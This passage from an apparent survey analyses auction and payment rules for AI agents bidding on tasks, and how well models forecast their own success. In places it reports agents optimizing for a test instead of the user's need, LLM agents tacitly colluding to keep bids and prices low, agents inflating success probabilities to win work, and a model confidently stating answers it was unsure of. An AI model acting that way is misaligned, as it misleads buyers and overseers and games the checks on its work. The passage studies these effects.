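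C's expected loss equals the welfare lost because of its claim, since the task has moved from a seller with a surplus of $5.25 to one with a surplus of $2.62. The buyer collects slightly more than before, $5.25 instead of $4.81, as long as C can pay.

If C sincerely believes that it can't fail, it submits the same bid, wins on the same terms, and loses the same $2.63 on average, although it expected to gain $2.75. The rule gives an agent a reason to report its beliefs honestly but doesn't make them accurate.

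Smaller exaggerations often have no effect on the outcome. C would have to claim a probability above 86% to win. A gets the same contract whether it claims 94% or 100%, because its own report doesn't affect its payment.

The rule uses only the score Vp − c, so A could just as well report a probability of 1 and a cost of $14.75, which also gives a score of $5.25. For this reason, Chen and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the score rather than its two parts. A buyer who wants to know the probability itself, perhaps to decide whether to keep another agent in reserve, can't assume that the reported figure is honest. Such bids are also poor evidence of an agent's calibration unless the agent's cost is known from another source.

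### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes a bidder that wants money. A language model doesn't spend what it earns, and its training may not have made it seek profit. Its operator does want profit, and can write bidding software or train the model so that bids follow the estimated surplus. If the operator instead submits the model's number unchanged, the payment rule affects that number only after losses prompt the operator to change something.

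The proof also covers only bidders that act independently. If the same company operates A and B, it can keep B out of the auction, which lowers H from $4.81 to $2.62 and raises A's expected profit from $0.44 to $2.63. Agents with different names may have the same operator, so a buyer can't tell from the number of bids how many operators are competing.

Another assumption is that bidders are risk-neutral, caring only about their average profit. For A, a success brings $1.39 and a failure costs $18.61, counting both the fine and the wasted work. A cautious operator might decline that gamble or bid less than its true surplus. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for providers that handle many queries, because each query adds little to the total risk. But the number of queries may have to be quite large. Over 100 tasks like this one, A would expect to earn $44 but would still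 have about a 20% chance of an overall loss, even if the failures were independent. The failures might not be independent, since a faulty update to the harness could cause many at once.

The bidder must also have a belief to report. An operator who has no idea whether the agent can fix a bug can still enter a number, but the theorem does not cover how to choose it. Chen and colleagues' version also requires that learning the rivals' bids would not change a bidder's estimate of its own chances.

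Finally, everyone must know in advance how the buyer will judge the work. In Chen and colleagues' auction, the buyer commits publicly to a test and a payment rule before the bidding starts. Without that commitment, the buyer could cheat by calling A's successful repair a failure, which would let it keep the repair and collect $4.81 instead of paying $15.19. The agent also has a reason to cheat, because passing the test is worth $20 to it even if the repair is bad. Chen and colleagues warn that providers may optimize for the test instead of what the user needs. Even when nobody cheats, errors in the test weaken the guarantees.

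The rule is more robust to agents that might not try. Porter and colleagues assume full effort in their model, but point out that their result for separate tasks also holds if an agent can skip the work to save its costs. Once A has won, it owes H whatever happens, so working is worthwhile as long as Vp exceeds c. Even C, after its false claim, loses less by doing the work ($2.63 on average) than by giving up ($5.25). The same reasoning applies to extra effort, since the winner gains the full value of any improvement in its chances and pays the full cost. Porter and colleagues leave open the case of agents that fail maliciously or irrationally.

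### Agents that can't pay for their failures

The fines can be large compared with the profits. In Porter and colleagues' example, the task is worth 210, and the winner succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 60. It expects a profit of 19, but if it fails, it loses 170, made up of the 60 it spent and a fine of 110. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that such fines may be undesirable and say they don't know how to minimize the agents' risk in general.

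Some agents may be unable to pay a fine, or may be able to walk away from it, which economists call limited liability. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, a 2002 conference paper, shows in a footnote that if agents have no costs and payments are never negative, claiming to be certain of success is a dominant strategy. An agent with positive costs has something to lose even without a fine, but an AI agent's running costs are often tiny compared with the value of the task.

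On the hard bug, the budget agent's cost is $0.25 and its chance of success is 23%. Suppose it falsely claims it is certain to succeed, while the premium agent honestly reports its surplus of $5.10. The budget agent wins, and would receive $4.90 for a success and owe a $5.10 fine for a failure. It loses $3.05 on average if it has to pay the fine, but gains 0.23 × 4.90 − 0.25 = $0.88 on average if it can't be made to pay.

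A deposit is the obvious remedy. Chen and colleagues suggest that each seller keep a reserve from which the buyer can take any fine, so the theory still holds. A deposit equal to the agent's own score is always enough, because a winner's fine is the runner-up's score, which can't exceed the winner's own. The budget agent would have to deposit $9.75 to claim certainty on a $10 task.

Deposits tie up money, though. An operator bidding on 1,000 tasks at once, each with a score of $5, would need $5,000 on deposit even if it expected to pay only a small part of that in fines. A small operator with an excellent agent might not have the money. A neutral party should probably also hold the deposit, because the buyer is tempted to declare failures.

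A cheaper alternative is a fixed fine. Fradkin and Krishnan use a failure penalty of $2 in a simulated auction. Each model bids alone against a secret limit, drawn at random between $0 and $1. If its bid is below the limit, it gets the task and receives the limit for a success or pays $2 for a failure. An agent breaks even with a bid of

b = (c + 2(1 − p)) / p.

The secret limit serves as the runner-up's bid, so an agent does best by bidding b. But with these numbers, even an agent with no costs can bid below $1 only if it believes its chance of success is more than two thirds.

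A fixed fine also keeps bids truthful when agents compete, provided the lowest bidder wins and receives the runner-up's bid if it succeeds. Depending on the size of the fine, the lowest bidder may still be the wrong agent. The next table shows the break-even bids, in dollars, of the three agents from the running example.

| Agent | Ordinary bug, no fine | $2 fine | $5 fine | Hard bug, no fine | $2 fine | $5 fine |
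|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.36 | 1.21 | 2.50 | 1.09 | 7.78 | 17.83 |
| Mid-priced | 0.60 | 1.01 | 1.63 | 0.96 | 2.81 | 5.58 |
| Premium | 3.16 | 3.26 | 3.42 | 3.70 | 4.17 | 4.88 |

A $2 fine correctly moves the ordinary bug from the budget agent to the mid-priced agent, but the mid-priced agent also wins the hard bug, which should go to the premium agent. A $5 fine assigns both bugs correctly. Above about $17, the fine gives reliability too much weight, and the premium agent wins the ordinary bug. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, the fine is H, so it adjusts to the task and the agent with the highest reported surplus always wins.

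Fines can be much smaller if the buyer can verify what the work cost. Nisan and Ronen showed in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001) that this verification makes many more payment rules workable, and Porter and colleagues adapted one of their rules to work that may fail. Under the adapted rule, the buyer reimburses the winner's actual cost and gives every bidder a small share of the realized surplus, which is negative if the work fails.

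Suppose each of the five sellers above receives a 1% share of the surplus. If A fails, the surplus is −$13.80, so A loses only $0.14. On average the buyer keeps 95% of the $5.25 surplus, or $4.99, which is more than the $4.81 it would get under the other rule. But the buyer now bears nearly all the risk, and the incentives are weak, since a false claim by C that wastes $2.63 would cost C less than 3 cents. Honesty is also no longer the best strategy against every set of rival bids, only when the other bidders are honest.

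Verifying an agent's costs is plausible when it runs on a commercial model and its operator can show the vendor's bill. It is harder when the model is self-hosted, or when a vendor bids with its own model and sets the price of its own tokens.

### When one task affects another

If the values of several tasks add up, the buyer can apply the rule to each task separately, and honest bidding remains a dominant strategy. This stops working when the tasks are worth more together than apart. Suppose that a repaired parser and a new set of tests are worth $10 together and nothing apart, and that only one agent can repair the parser and only one other can write the tests. If either agent were missing, the buyer would get nothing, so each agent contributes the full $10. A rule that keeps bids honest can pay each of them close to $10, or nearly $20 in total for work worth $10.

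Porter and colleagues prove that, with at least two agents and two tasks, no rule can at the same time make honesty a dominant strategy, assign the work efficiently, give honest agents a nonnegative expected profit and protect the buyer from expected losses. If the buyer accepts the risk of a loss, a rule can achieve the other three goals.

Honest bidding is harder to guarantee when one agent can start only after another has succeeded, because its prospects then depend on the other agent's true reliability as well as its own. Suppose the first agent claims a 50% chance of success but is sure to fail. The second agent never starts, yet it still owes a fine under the rule that Porter and colleagues propose for this case. If it knew about the lie, it would do better to lie as well, so that the work went elsewhere. Under their rule, honesty is an agent's best strategy when the other agents are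 honest, which is a weaker guarantee than dominance.

### Why rewarding accurate forecasts is not enough

A buyer might get honest probabilities more directly by paying agents for accurate forecasts. A scoring rule measures accuracy by comparing the stated probability with what happens. It is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the highest average score only by stating its true belief. A common example is the quadratic score. If a forecaster says an event has probability p, its score is twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum p² + (1 − p)².

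Scoring rules work well for events such as tomorrow's weather, which the forecast doesn't affect. In an auction, the forecasts decide who does the work, and the buyer never finds out how the losers would have done. Suppose the buyer reimburses the winner's costs and also pays it the quadratic score of its forecast in dollars. On the hard bug, if the budget agent honestly forecasts 23%, it loses to the premium agent and earns nothing. If it claims 54%, its reported surplus is $5.15, just above the premium agent's $5.10, so it wins and earns an average score of $0.45. The honest forecast would have earned an average of $0.65, but only if the agent had been given the job.

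The budget agent misreports to get the job. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier analyzes this conflict of interest for any expert with a stake in the decision, and designs scoring rules that compensate the expert when the decision goes against its interests.

A forecaster with no stake in the decision may also have a reason to lie, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A company wants to invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. The company pays the expert for improving the current forecast, but only for the option it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, where the expert has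 improved nothing and earns nothing. If the expert says wind is sure to fail, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm first identified this problem in 2010. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they showed that with a single forecaster and a scoring rule that treats all outcomes symmetrically, a decision maker can't be sure of identifying and taking the best action.

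One solution is for the decision maker to choose at random, giving every option some chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a market of several forecasters needs this randomness for its incentives to be strictly proper. The decision maker must also divide each score by the probability of choosing the option it tested. The forecaster's expected score is then the same as if the decision maker had tested every option, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice.

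For the hard bug, the buyer might assign the task to the premium agent 98% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time. The lost surplus would average only about 3 cents per task. But when the budget agent got the task, the buyer would have to multiply its score by 100, so a single payment could approach $100 on a task worth $10.

Chen, Kash and colleagues also describe a method with no random choice. The company asks a single expert to recommend an investment and pays the expert a percentage of the profit. Both then want the most profitable investment, so the company can always follow the advice. Porter and colleagues' rule applies the same principle by giving the winner the whole value of the result, minus a charge that its own bid can't affect.

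Their rule doesn't test the losers' forecasts either. In the earlier example, B could have raised its bid from $4.81 to $5.20, reducing A's expected profit to $0.05 at no cost to B. B's only reason not to try this is that it doesn't know A's bid. If A had bid $5.00, B would have won the task and expected to lose $0.19.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes another way around the impossibility, in which several forecasters compete for scores that always add up to zero. They then have no incentive to steer the decision, and the decision maker can always take the best action. The method suits a panel of experts who can all assess every option, but it is harder to apply to a task auction, where an agent's operator may be the only one with information about the agent's chances of success.

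## Auctions where agents pay what they bid, and work done in several steps

Under Porter and colleagues' rule, agents do best by bidding honestly, but the winner pays an amount it can't check. On the ordinary bug, the mid-priced agent has a surplus of $7.80 and owes the runner-up's score of $6.75. A platform that keeps the payment could falsely report that the runner-up scored $7.70 and collect another 95 cents. Under a pay-your-bid rule, the agent knows its payment before it bids, so it needn't trust anyone's report of a second price.

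Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, defend this simpler rule, which large display advertising markets already use. In their version, agents bid for the right to do a task. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, does the work at its own expense and collects a reward that depends on the result. If the reward is V for a success and nothing for a failure, the right to the task is worth the agent's surplus, Vp − c.

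An agent that bids less than its surplus can expect a profit whenever it wins, whatever the others do, so the auction is fairly safe for unsophisticated bidders. The auction also gives every agent a reason to bid below its surplus.

### How far to shade

Suppose two agents compete, and each one's surplus is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10. Each agent knows only its own surplus. An agent with a surplus of $8 expects its rival to bid half the rival's surplus, so the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $5. A bid of b then wins with probability b/5, for an expected profit of (8 − b) × b/5. This is $3.00 for a bid of $3, $3.20 for a bid of $4 and $3.00 for a bid of $5.

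The best bid is therefore $4, half the agent's own surplus. The same calculation gives half for any other surplus, so if both agents bid half, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Economists call this an equilibrium. With n bidders of this kind, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of the surplus, so against nine rivals the agent would bid $7.20. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula as a benchmark.

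*Open vs. Sealed* (2026) states the general principle that each of several evenly matched bidders should bid the expected value of its strongest rival, assuming it has won. If the $8 agent beats its single rival, the rival's surplus is between $0 and $8 and averages $4, so the agent bids $4. On average, the platform collects as much as it would under the second-price rule. Because both agents shade their bids by the same proportion, the one with the higher surplus still wins.

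When agents differ in strength, they shade their bids by different proportions. Suppose the second agent is stronger, with a surplus anywhere between $0 and $20. It can shade more because its rival usually has a smaller surplus, while the weaker agent has to shade less. In equilibrium, the weak agent bids about $4.65 when its surplus is $8, and the strong agent bids about $3.97 when its surplus is $9. The weak agent wins the task, even though giving it to the strong agent would have produced $1 more surplus.

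The strong agent has no reason to correct this. Raising its bid from $3.97 to $4.65 would increase its chance of winning from 71% to 80%, but its profit from a win would fall from $5.03 to $4.35, so its expected profit would drop from $3.57 to $3.48. Averaged over all possible draws, however, misallocation wastes only about $0.20 of a possible $10.83, or 2%.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how large such losses can get. It is the lowest ratio of expected welfare in equilibrium to the best achievable welfare, over all distributions of surplus and all equilibria. For a first-price auction of a single task, the ratio is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%), or at least 1 − 1/e² (about 86.5%) if the agents' surpluses are independent.

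Agents' surpluses are rarely independent, because a hard task lowers every agent's chances of success. But the agents can all see the task, and Trivedi and colleagues prove that the 86.5% bound still holds approximately if the surpluses are nearly independent once the task is known.

Their main result concerns close competition. Suppose the best agent's surplus averages $10, and at least two agents always have a surplus of $5 or more. The winning bid can't stay below $5, because one of those two agents would be losing and could profit by outbidding the winner. No agent bids more than its surplus, so welfare is at least $5. The equilibrium also captures at least 63% of the other $5, which brings the total to $8.16, or about 82% of the best possible. In general, if two agents always reach a fraction α of the best agent's average surplus, the bound is

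(1 − 1/e) + α/e.

Trivedi and colleagues call this a competitive floor. Since two good agents won't be available for every task, their full theorem allows the floor to fail sometimes. If at least m agents reach it with probability 1 − ε, the bound becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α × max(0, 1/e − S),

where the penalty S grows with ε and shrinks as m increases. The penalty can be severe. For a floor at 90% of the best average surplus that holds on 90% of tasks, two competitors guarantee no more than the general 63%. Four guarantee about 74%, and sixteen about 84%.

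The theorem assumes that each agent knows its own expected surplus and how its rivals' surpluses are distributed. An agent must know its odds of success, though not whether it will succeed. If agents misjudge their odds, the theorem guarantees only a share of the surplus they expect to produce, and they may expect much more than they can deliver.

### A simulated market of 110 models

To see how large the losses are in practice, Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions with EmbedLLM, a dataset of 112 language models' results on more than 30,000 questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They used the 110 models whose size they could determine. They set a model's chance of answering a question correctly to its success rate on the 16 most similar questions, and made its cost proportional to its size. They gave each bidder its own value for the question and told it which of 20 broad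 groups the question belonged to, but gave it only the distribution of its rivals' values in that group.

In equilibrium, the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare. It still achieved 98.8% when bidders always picked, from their nearly optimal bids, the one that reduced welfare most. The theorem guaranteed only 79.9% for this market. Sending every question in a group to that group's best model achieved 89.4%.

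The ten-point lead over that simple router arises because the router knew only each question's group. With the bidders' estimates, it would score 100%. The simulation therefore measures the loss from shading, about 1%, and assumes the agents' self-knowledge. The estimates came from graded answers to similar questions, and a platform could keep that record as easily as an agent could.

In smaller markets, shading does more damage when the winner has no close competitor. In one market, where a strong general model faced three weaker, specialized ones, the runner-up's value was 35.6% below the winner's on average. The winner shaded its bid by 29.1%, and the harmful equilibrium lost 5.1% of welfare. The loss was only 0.8% in a market of similar quality with two general models and two weak ones.

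A platform can supply the missing competitor by entering its own model and publicly bidding that model's full value, which acts as a minimum price. It can also exclude weak agents before the auction. In the simulations, this slightly improved the worst outcomes, but stricter filters did harm because they also removed models that were best for particular questions. When only the leading model in each group could bid, welfare fell to about 91%.

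### Buying, improving and reselling unfinished work

When different agents do different steps of a job, someone must decide how much of the reward each step deserves. Gemp and colleagues use a chain of auctions to decide this, in which the agents trade the unfinished work. The highest bidder buys the task in its current state, improves it at its own cost and sells the result in the next auction. The last owner submits the work and collects the reward. Every other agent earns its resale price, minus the price it paid and its own costs.

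Suppose a repair is worth $10 and an attempt costs $1. The repair agent succeeds 60% of the time when it has only the bug report, so the report is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = $5 to it. If another agent first writes a test that reproduces the crash, the repair agent succeeds 90% of the time, and the report with the test is worth $8 to it. An agent that can write the test for $0.50 could resell the report with the test for as much as $8, so it can pay up to $7.50 for the report alone and outbid the repair agent.

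The bidding has now determined, without a central planner, that somebody should reproduce the crash first. It also rewards good work, since a sloppy test that raised the chance of success only to 70% would bring at most $6. Agents earlier in the chain receive part of the final reward because every buyer bids according to what it expects the next one to pay.

In an early scheme of this kind, John Holland's bucket brigade of 1985, each winner paid its bid to the winner of the previous step. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues built on this idea in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), proving that under the second-price rule, there is an equilibrium in which every agent bids the full long-run value of letting it act next, and these bids select the best sequence of steps. Honest bidding isn't a dominant strategy here, because what a piece of work is worth to an agent depends on how later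 agents bid.

In this scheme, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. A buyer could therefore bid $1,000 for the reproduced crash and still pay $7, and earlier agents would start competing for that $1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent it, they put at least two identical copies of every agent in the market, so the two highest bids are equal. In a simulated chain with a reward only at the end, agents without copies failed to learn the best sequence.

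Gemp and colleagues object that companies would never create such copies. If the two highest bids are equal, the winner pays the full value it places on the work, so it makes no profit and has no reason to take part. An operator also wouldn't want its best agent to compete against a duplicate. A real market is more likely to contain agents that are similar but not identical, so the best one can still make a profit.

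### Why one buyer is not enough

Too little competition is worse than a thin margin. If only one agent can repair the reproduced crash, it can offer a few cents for work worth $8 to it. The agent that wrote the test then loses nearly $0.50 on every job and soon stops writing tests.

Gemp and colleagues showed such a collapse in a synthetic translation market with no real text. Each agent represented a translator between two languages, and a completed task earned $1. Translating French directly into English cost $0.50, but translating it through Spanish cost only $0.02. With one agent for each language pair, the only buyer of Spanish text paid almost nothing for it, so the French–Spanish agent couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy removed a bidder from an earlier auction, which could leave only one buyer there, so the failure spread backward through the network.

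When several agents with slightly different costs served each language pair, the market recovered. It selected the cheapest route from French to Korean, which went through Spanish and English and cost $0.04.

The authors compared three payment rules. The table applies them to the reproduced crash, assuming it is worth $8 to one repair agent and $7 to another.

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform adds | If the $8 agent is the only buyer |
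|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | $7 | $8 | $1 | Buyer pays $0, platform adds $8 |
| Credit-conserving | $7 | $7 | $0 | Buyer pays $0, seller receives $0 |
| Pay-your-bid | Its bid, just over $7 if it knows its rival | The same | $0 | Both amounts close to $0 |

The second-price rule keeps the chain working even with a single buyer, but the platform has to subsidize it. In the translation market, the subsidy at the Spanish step was $0.88 on a task worth $1. The other two rules need no subsidy, but the chain fails under them when there is no competition.

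Gemp and colleagues prefer the pay-your-bid rule and argue that the credit-conserving rule passes too little money back to earlier agents. This argument seems weak. Evenly matched bidders pay the same on average under both rules, the two amounts in the table are almost equal, and all three rules worked in the translation market once there was enough competition. Transparency is a better reason to prefer the pay-your-bid rule, since under the credit-conserving rule the buyer again has to trust a reported second price.

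The pay-your-bid version also kept its agents profitable in tests with real language models. But the steps must follow one another, so agents can't work in parallel, and each agent considers only its next sale.

### Estimating rivals as well as oneself

Shading requires an agent to predict its rivals' bids as well as its own surplus, while honest bidding under the second-price rule requires only the second prediction. Suppose the $8 agent from the first example estimates its own surplus perfectly but wrongly believes that its rival never bids more than $2. It bids $2, wins 40% of the time instead of 80%, and earns $2.40 on average instead of $3.20. In another 40% of cases, the task goes to the rival even though the rival's surplus is lower.

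Shah and colleagues told each bidder what the item was worth to it, so their private-value experiments test bidding separately from self-assessment. They estimate from published studies that human bidders deviate from the theoretical bid by an average of 24.8% in first-price auctions and 5.6% in second-price auctions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did worse under the first-price rule. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly the theoretical amount. Working out how far to bid below an item's value may therefore be easy for newer models once they have information about the kind of rivals they face.

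In a live market, agents must learn about their rivals from wins and losses. Gemp and colleagues train each agent's bidding network to estimate both what the work is worth to the agent and how far below that value to bid. Their most successful method bids a little lower after each win and a little higher after each loss. Another method draws a random guess from the agent's beliefs about the strongest rival bid and bids that amount. Even if those beliefs are centered on the truth, half of the guesses are too low, so the agent loses half the auctions it should win.

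A third method always chooses the bid with the highest expected profit. It tends to stop learning too early, because a low bid that loses only confirms its prediction. These last two methods performed poorly when only two agents served each language pair, but both succeeded with four. Learning about rivals was therefore hardest in markets with few agents, where shading also does the most damage.

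### Collusion among bidders

The bounds on welfare apply to a single auction. Agents that meet thousands of times may learn to keep their bids low, and the payment rule affects how easily they can do so. Under the second-price rule, a group can agree that one member will bid its full value while the rest stay out, and none of the rest could profit by breaking the agreement. Under the pay-your-bid rule, the chosen winner has to bid low to benefit, so any partner can outbid it cheaply.

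Agents can still end up bidding low under that rule. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language-model agents bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions. The item was worth the same to both agents, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, neither of which suggested cooperating. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below full value, and their average profit was 11.5% of the item's value. Agents told instead that higher bids win more often made an average profit of 0.6%.

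Those auctions took place in early 2024, and most later evidence comes from markets where sellers set prices. When Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment in 2026 with GPT-5.2, two sellers charged an average of 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. These results may not fully apply to task auctions, because a seller who charges slightly more than a rival usually keeps some customers, while an agent that bids slightly less than a rival loses the whole task.

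Using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers that could see one another's past prices but could not communicate. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit a monopolist could make, four copies of a small Gemini model captured 72%, and four copies of a DeepSeek model captured 24%. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones, but the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive. All the models were their providers' cheapest, with reasoning kept to a minimum.

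*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives more reason to think that differences between agents limit collusion. Two patient agents raised prices by 22%, but a patient agent paired with one that cared mainly about immediate profit raised them by only 10%. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, but four raised them by only 11% and five by 3%. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange private messages, and groups that mixed models were not always less prone to collusion.

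Bidders that share a model can also cost the platform money without any strategy. Suppose two bids are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. The higher bid averages $0.67 if the two are independent, but only $0.50 if they are always equal. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, an auditor who examines one bidder at a time can't detect the difference, however long the record, because each bidder's own bids look the same in both cases.

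They looked for this effect in twenty models from nineteen developers, each deployed with three different prompts. After they controlled for the item's visible features, bids from two deployments of the same model had a correlation of 0.053, while bids from different models had almost none (0.0001). The effect is real but small, since a correlation of 0.053 between two normally distributed bids reduces the platform's gain from having a second bidder by less than 3%.

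Shared models also complicate the argument from competitive floors. Trivedi and colleagues expect close competition partly because developers distill strong models into cheaper ones that perform similarly. But agents built on these models raise the floor only if they bid against each other. Xu and colleagues recommend that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. They studied auctions in which companies compete to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. In those auctions, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators.

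## How well agents predict their own success

Every payment rule described so far depends on the agent's estimate of its own chance of success. An agent that bids honestly passes that estimate, with its errors, on to the buyer. Several research groups have measured these errors by asking models how likely they are to succeed at a task and comparing the answers with their actual results.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

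A calibrated agent solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is a separate skill: giving higher probabilities to the tasks it will solve than to the ones it will fail. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Ties count as half, a convention that *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) also follows. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

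The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. If the true chance is p and the agent states q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only if the agent states the true chance, so Hathidara (2026) could use the score as a training reward in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. For a single forecast, the quadratic score from the discussion of payment rules is one minus twice the Brier score.

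Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and solves six. The table compares four sets of forecasts it might have made. The last column assumes that each task comes with a contract that pays the agent $1 for a success and costs it $1 for a failure, and that the agent accepts the contract whenever it forecasts a chance of success above 50%.

| Forecasts | Six solved tasks | Four failed tasks | AUROC | Brier score | Profit |
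|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% on all | 60% on all | 0.50 | 0.24 | $2 |
| Informed | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | 0.71 | 0.20 | $3 |
| Inflated | 95% on all | 85% on all | 1.00 | 0.29 | $2 |
| Inflated, then corrected | 100% on all | 0% on all | 1.00 | 0.00 | $6 |

The flat forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't show which tasks suit the agent. The inflated forecasts average 91%, which is overconfident by 31 percentage points, and have the worst Brier score of the four. But a buyer with enough past results could learn that 95% from this agent means success and 85% means failure. This correction wouldn't work for the flat forecasts, because they are the same for every task.

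### What an auction needs from a forecast

An auction needs forecasts that are comparable between agents to choose the right winner. If every agent in the running example overstated its chances by 10 points, each score Vp − c would rise by $1 and the same agent would win. But the wrong agent can win if some overstate their chances more than others. On the ordinary bug, the mid-priced agent leads the budget agent by $1.05, so the budget agent wins if it alone overstates its chances by 11 points. If each agent gave the same forecast for every task, the auction would always pick the same winner, and a buyer could do that without an auction.

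Prices depend on the absolute level of the forecasts. Porter and colleagues' rule subtracts the runner-up's score from the winner's payment, so if the runner-up inflates its forecast by 10 points, the winner receives $1 less, even if the right agent wins.

An agent needs both calibration and discrimination to decide which work to decline. An attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of success, p, is above c/V, which is 30% for the premium agent and 2.5% for the budget agent. The agent's forecasts must be accurate near that threshold and vary enough to fall on both sides of it.

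### Why confidence in finished work is no substitute

Many studies of AI confidence ask a model how sure it is of an answer it has already given. An agent that bids on work must predict its success before starting, and the two kinds of estimate can differ greatly in quality. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models answer research questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, the average AUROC was 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested, including stated confidence, averaged more than 0.60.

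Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to agents changing direction during a run, because confidence in an abandoned idea has little to do with the final answer. On one benchmark, agents gave up a line of search and tried another at least once in 87% of runs, and they switched an average of 8.5 times per run.

Confidence in finished work still helps an operator decide whether to submit a result or try again. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports one coding test in which a method based on past episodes ranked finished answers by confidence. The most confident tenth were 98% accurate, and the least confident tenth were 28% accurate. But this estimate is available only after the buyer has assigned the task and the agent has spent the money.

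The same distinction applies to developers' own reports. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. These cases concern the answers the model gave, and they don't show how well it would predict its success on a repair it hasn't started.

### Forecasts by models from 2024 and 2025

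*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on forecasts by Llama, GPT and Claude models. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the first, each model read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Each model then attempted the tasks in a separate session. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved a task before estimating its chance.

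Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and discrimination, measured by AUROC, seemed to improve too. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, though several discriminated better than most Claude models.

In the second experiment, a model was offered nine contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. It could see the full history of earlier contracts when making each decision.

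To build the contracts, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They made one sequence of nine contracts for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, giving 2⁹ = 512 sequences, so half of all contracts were solvable. An agent that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its success perfectly would average $4.50 per sequence.

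Only some models learned from failure. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting too many contracts but was accepting about half by the fifth, and its profit rose. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also became much more profitable, though Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet. Even at the end, all the models' average forecasts were above 50%, although half the tasks in their histories had been beyond them.

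The profitable models had mostly become more cautious rather than better at telling which tasks they could do. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve. Its average forecast fell only slightly, but it accepted a much smaller share of contracts.

Barkan and colleagues explain this pattern by inferring each model's attitude to risk from its choices. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a cutoff where the model accepted contracts with forecasts above it and declined the rest. These cutoffs matched nearly all the decisions. A bidder that maximizes average profit would use a cutoff of 50%. If a model with no winnings instead accepts only above 80%, it is indifferent at exactly 80%, so a $1 loss must count four times as much as a $1 gain. If most of its forecasts are just above 80%, a small drop in confidence makes it decline many contracts.

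All the models were averse to risk, and their choices were roughly rational given their beliefs. They made poor decisions because those beliefs were too optimistic. The models wrote down the probability immediately before deciding, so their choices may match their beliefs partly because they were following the number they had just written.

This is a problem for auctions that compute bids from stated probabilities, such as Fradkin and Krishnan's. Sonnet 3.5's choices improved much more than its stated probabilities did, so bids computed only from those probabilities would not reflect most of what the model had learned.

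The contracts also didn't test whether a model knew its own particular strengths, which matters for choosing between agents. The original models had all solved or all failed each task, so a model could do well just by recognizing which tasks were hard for everyone.

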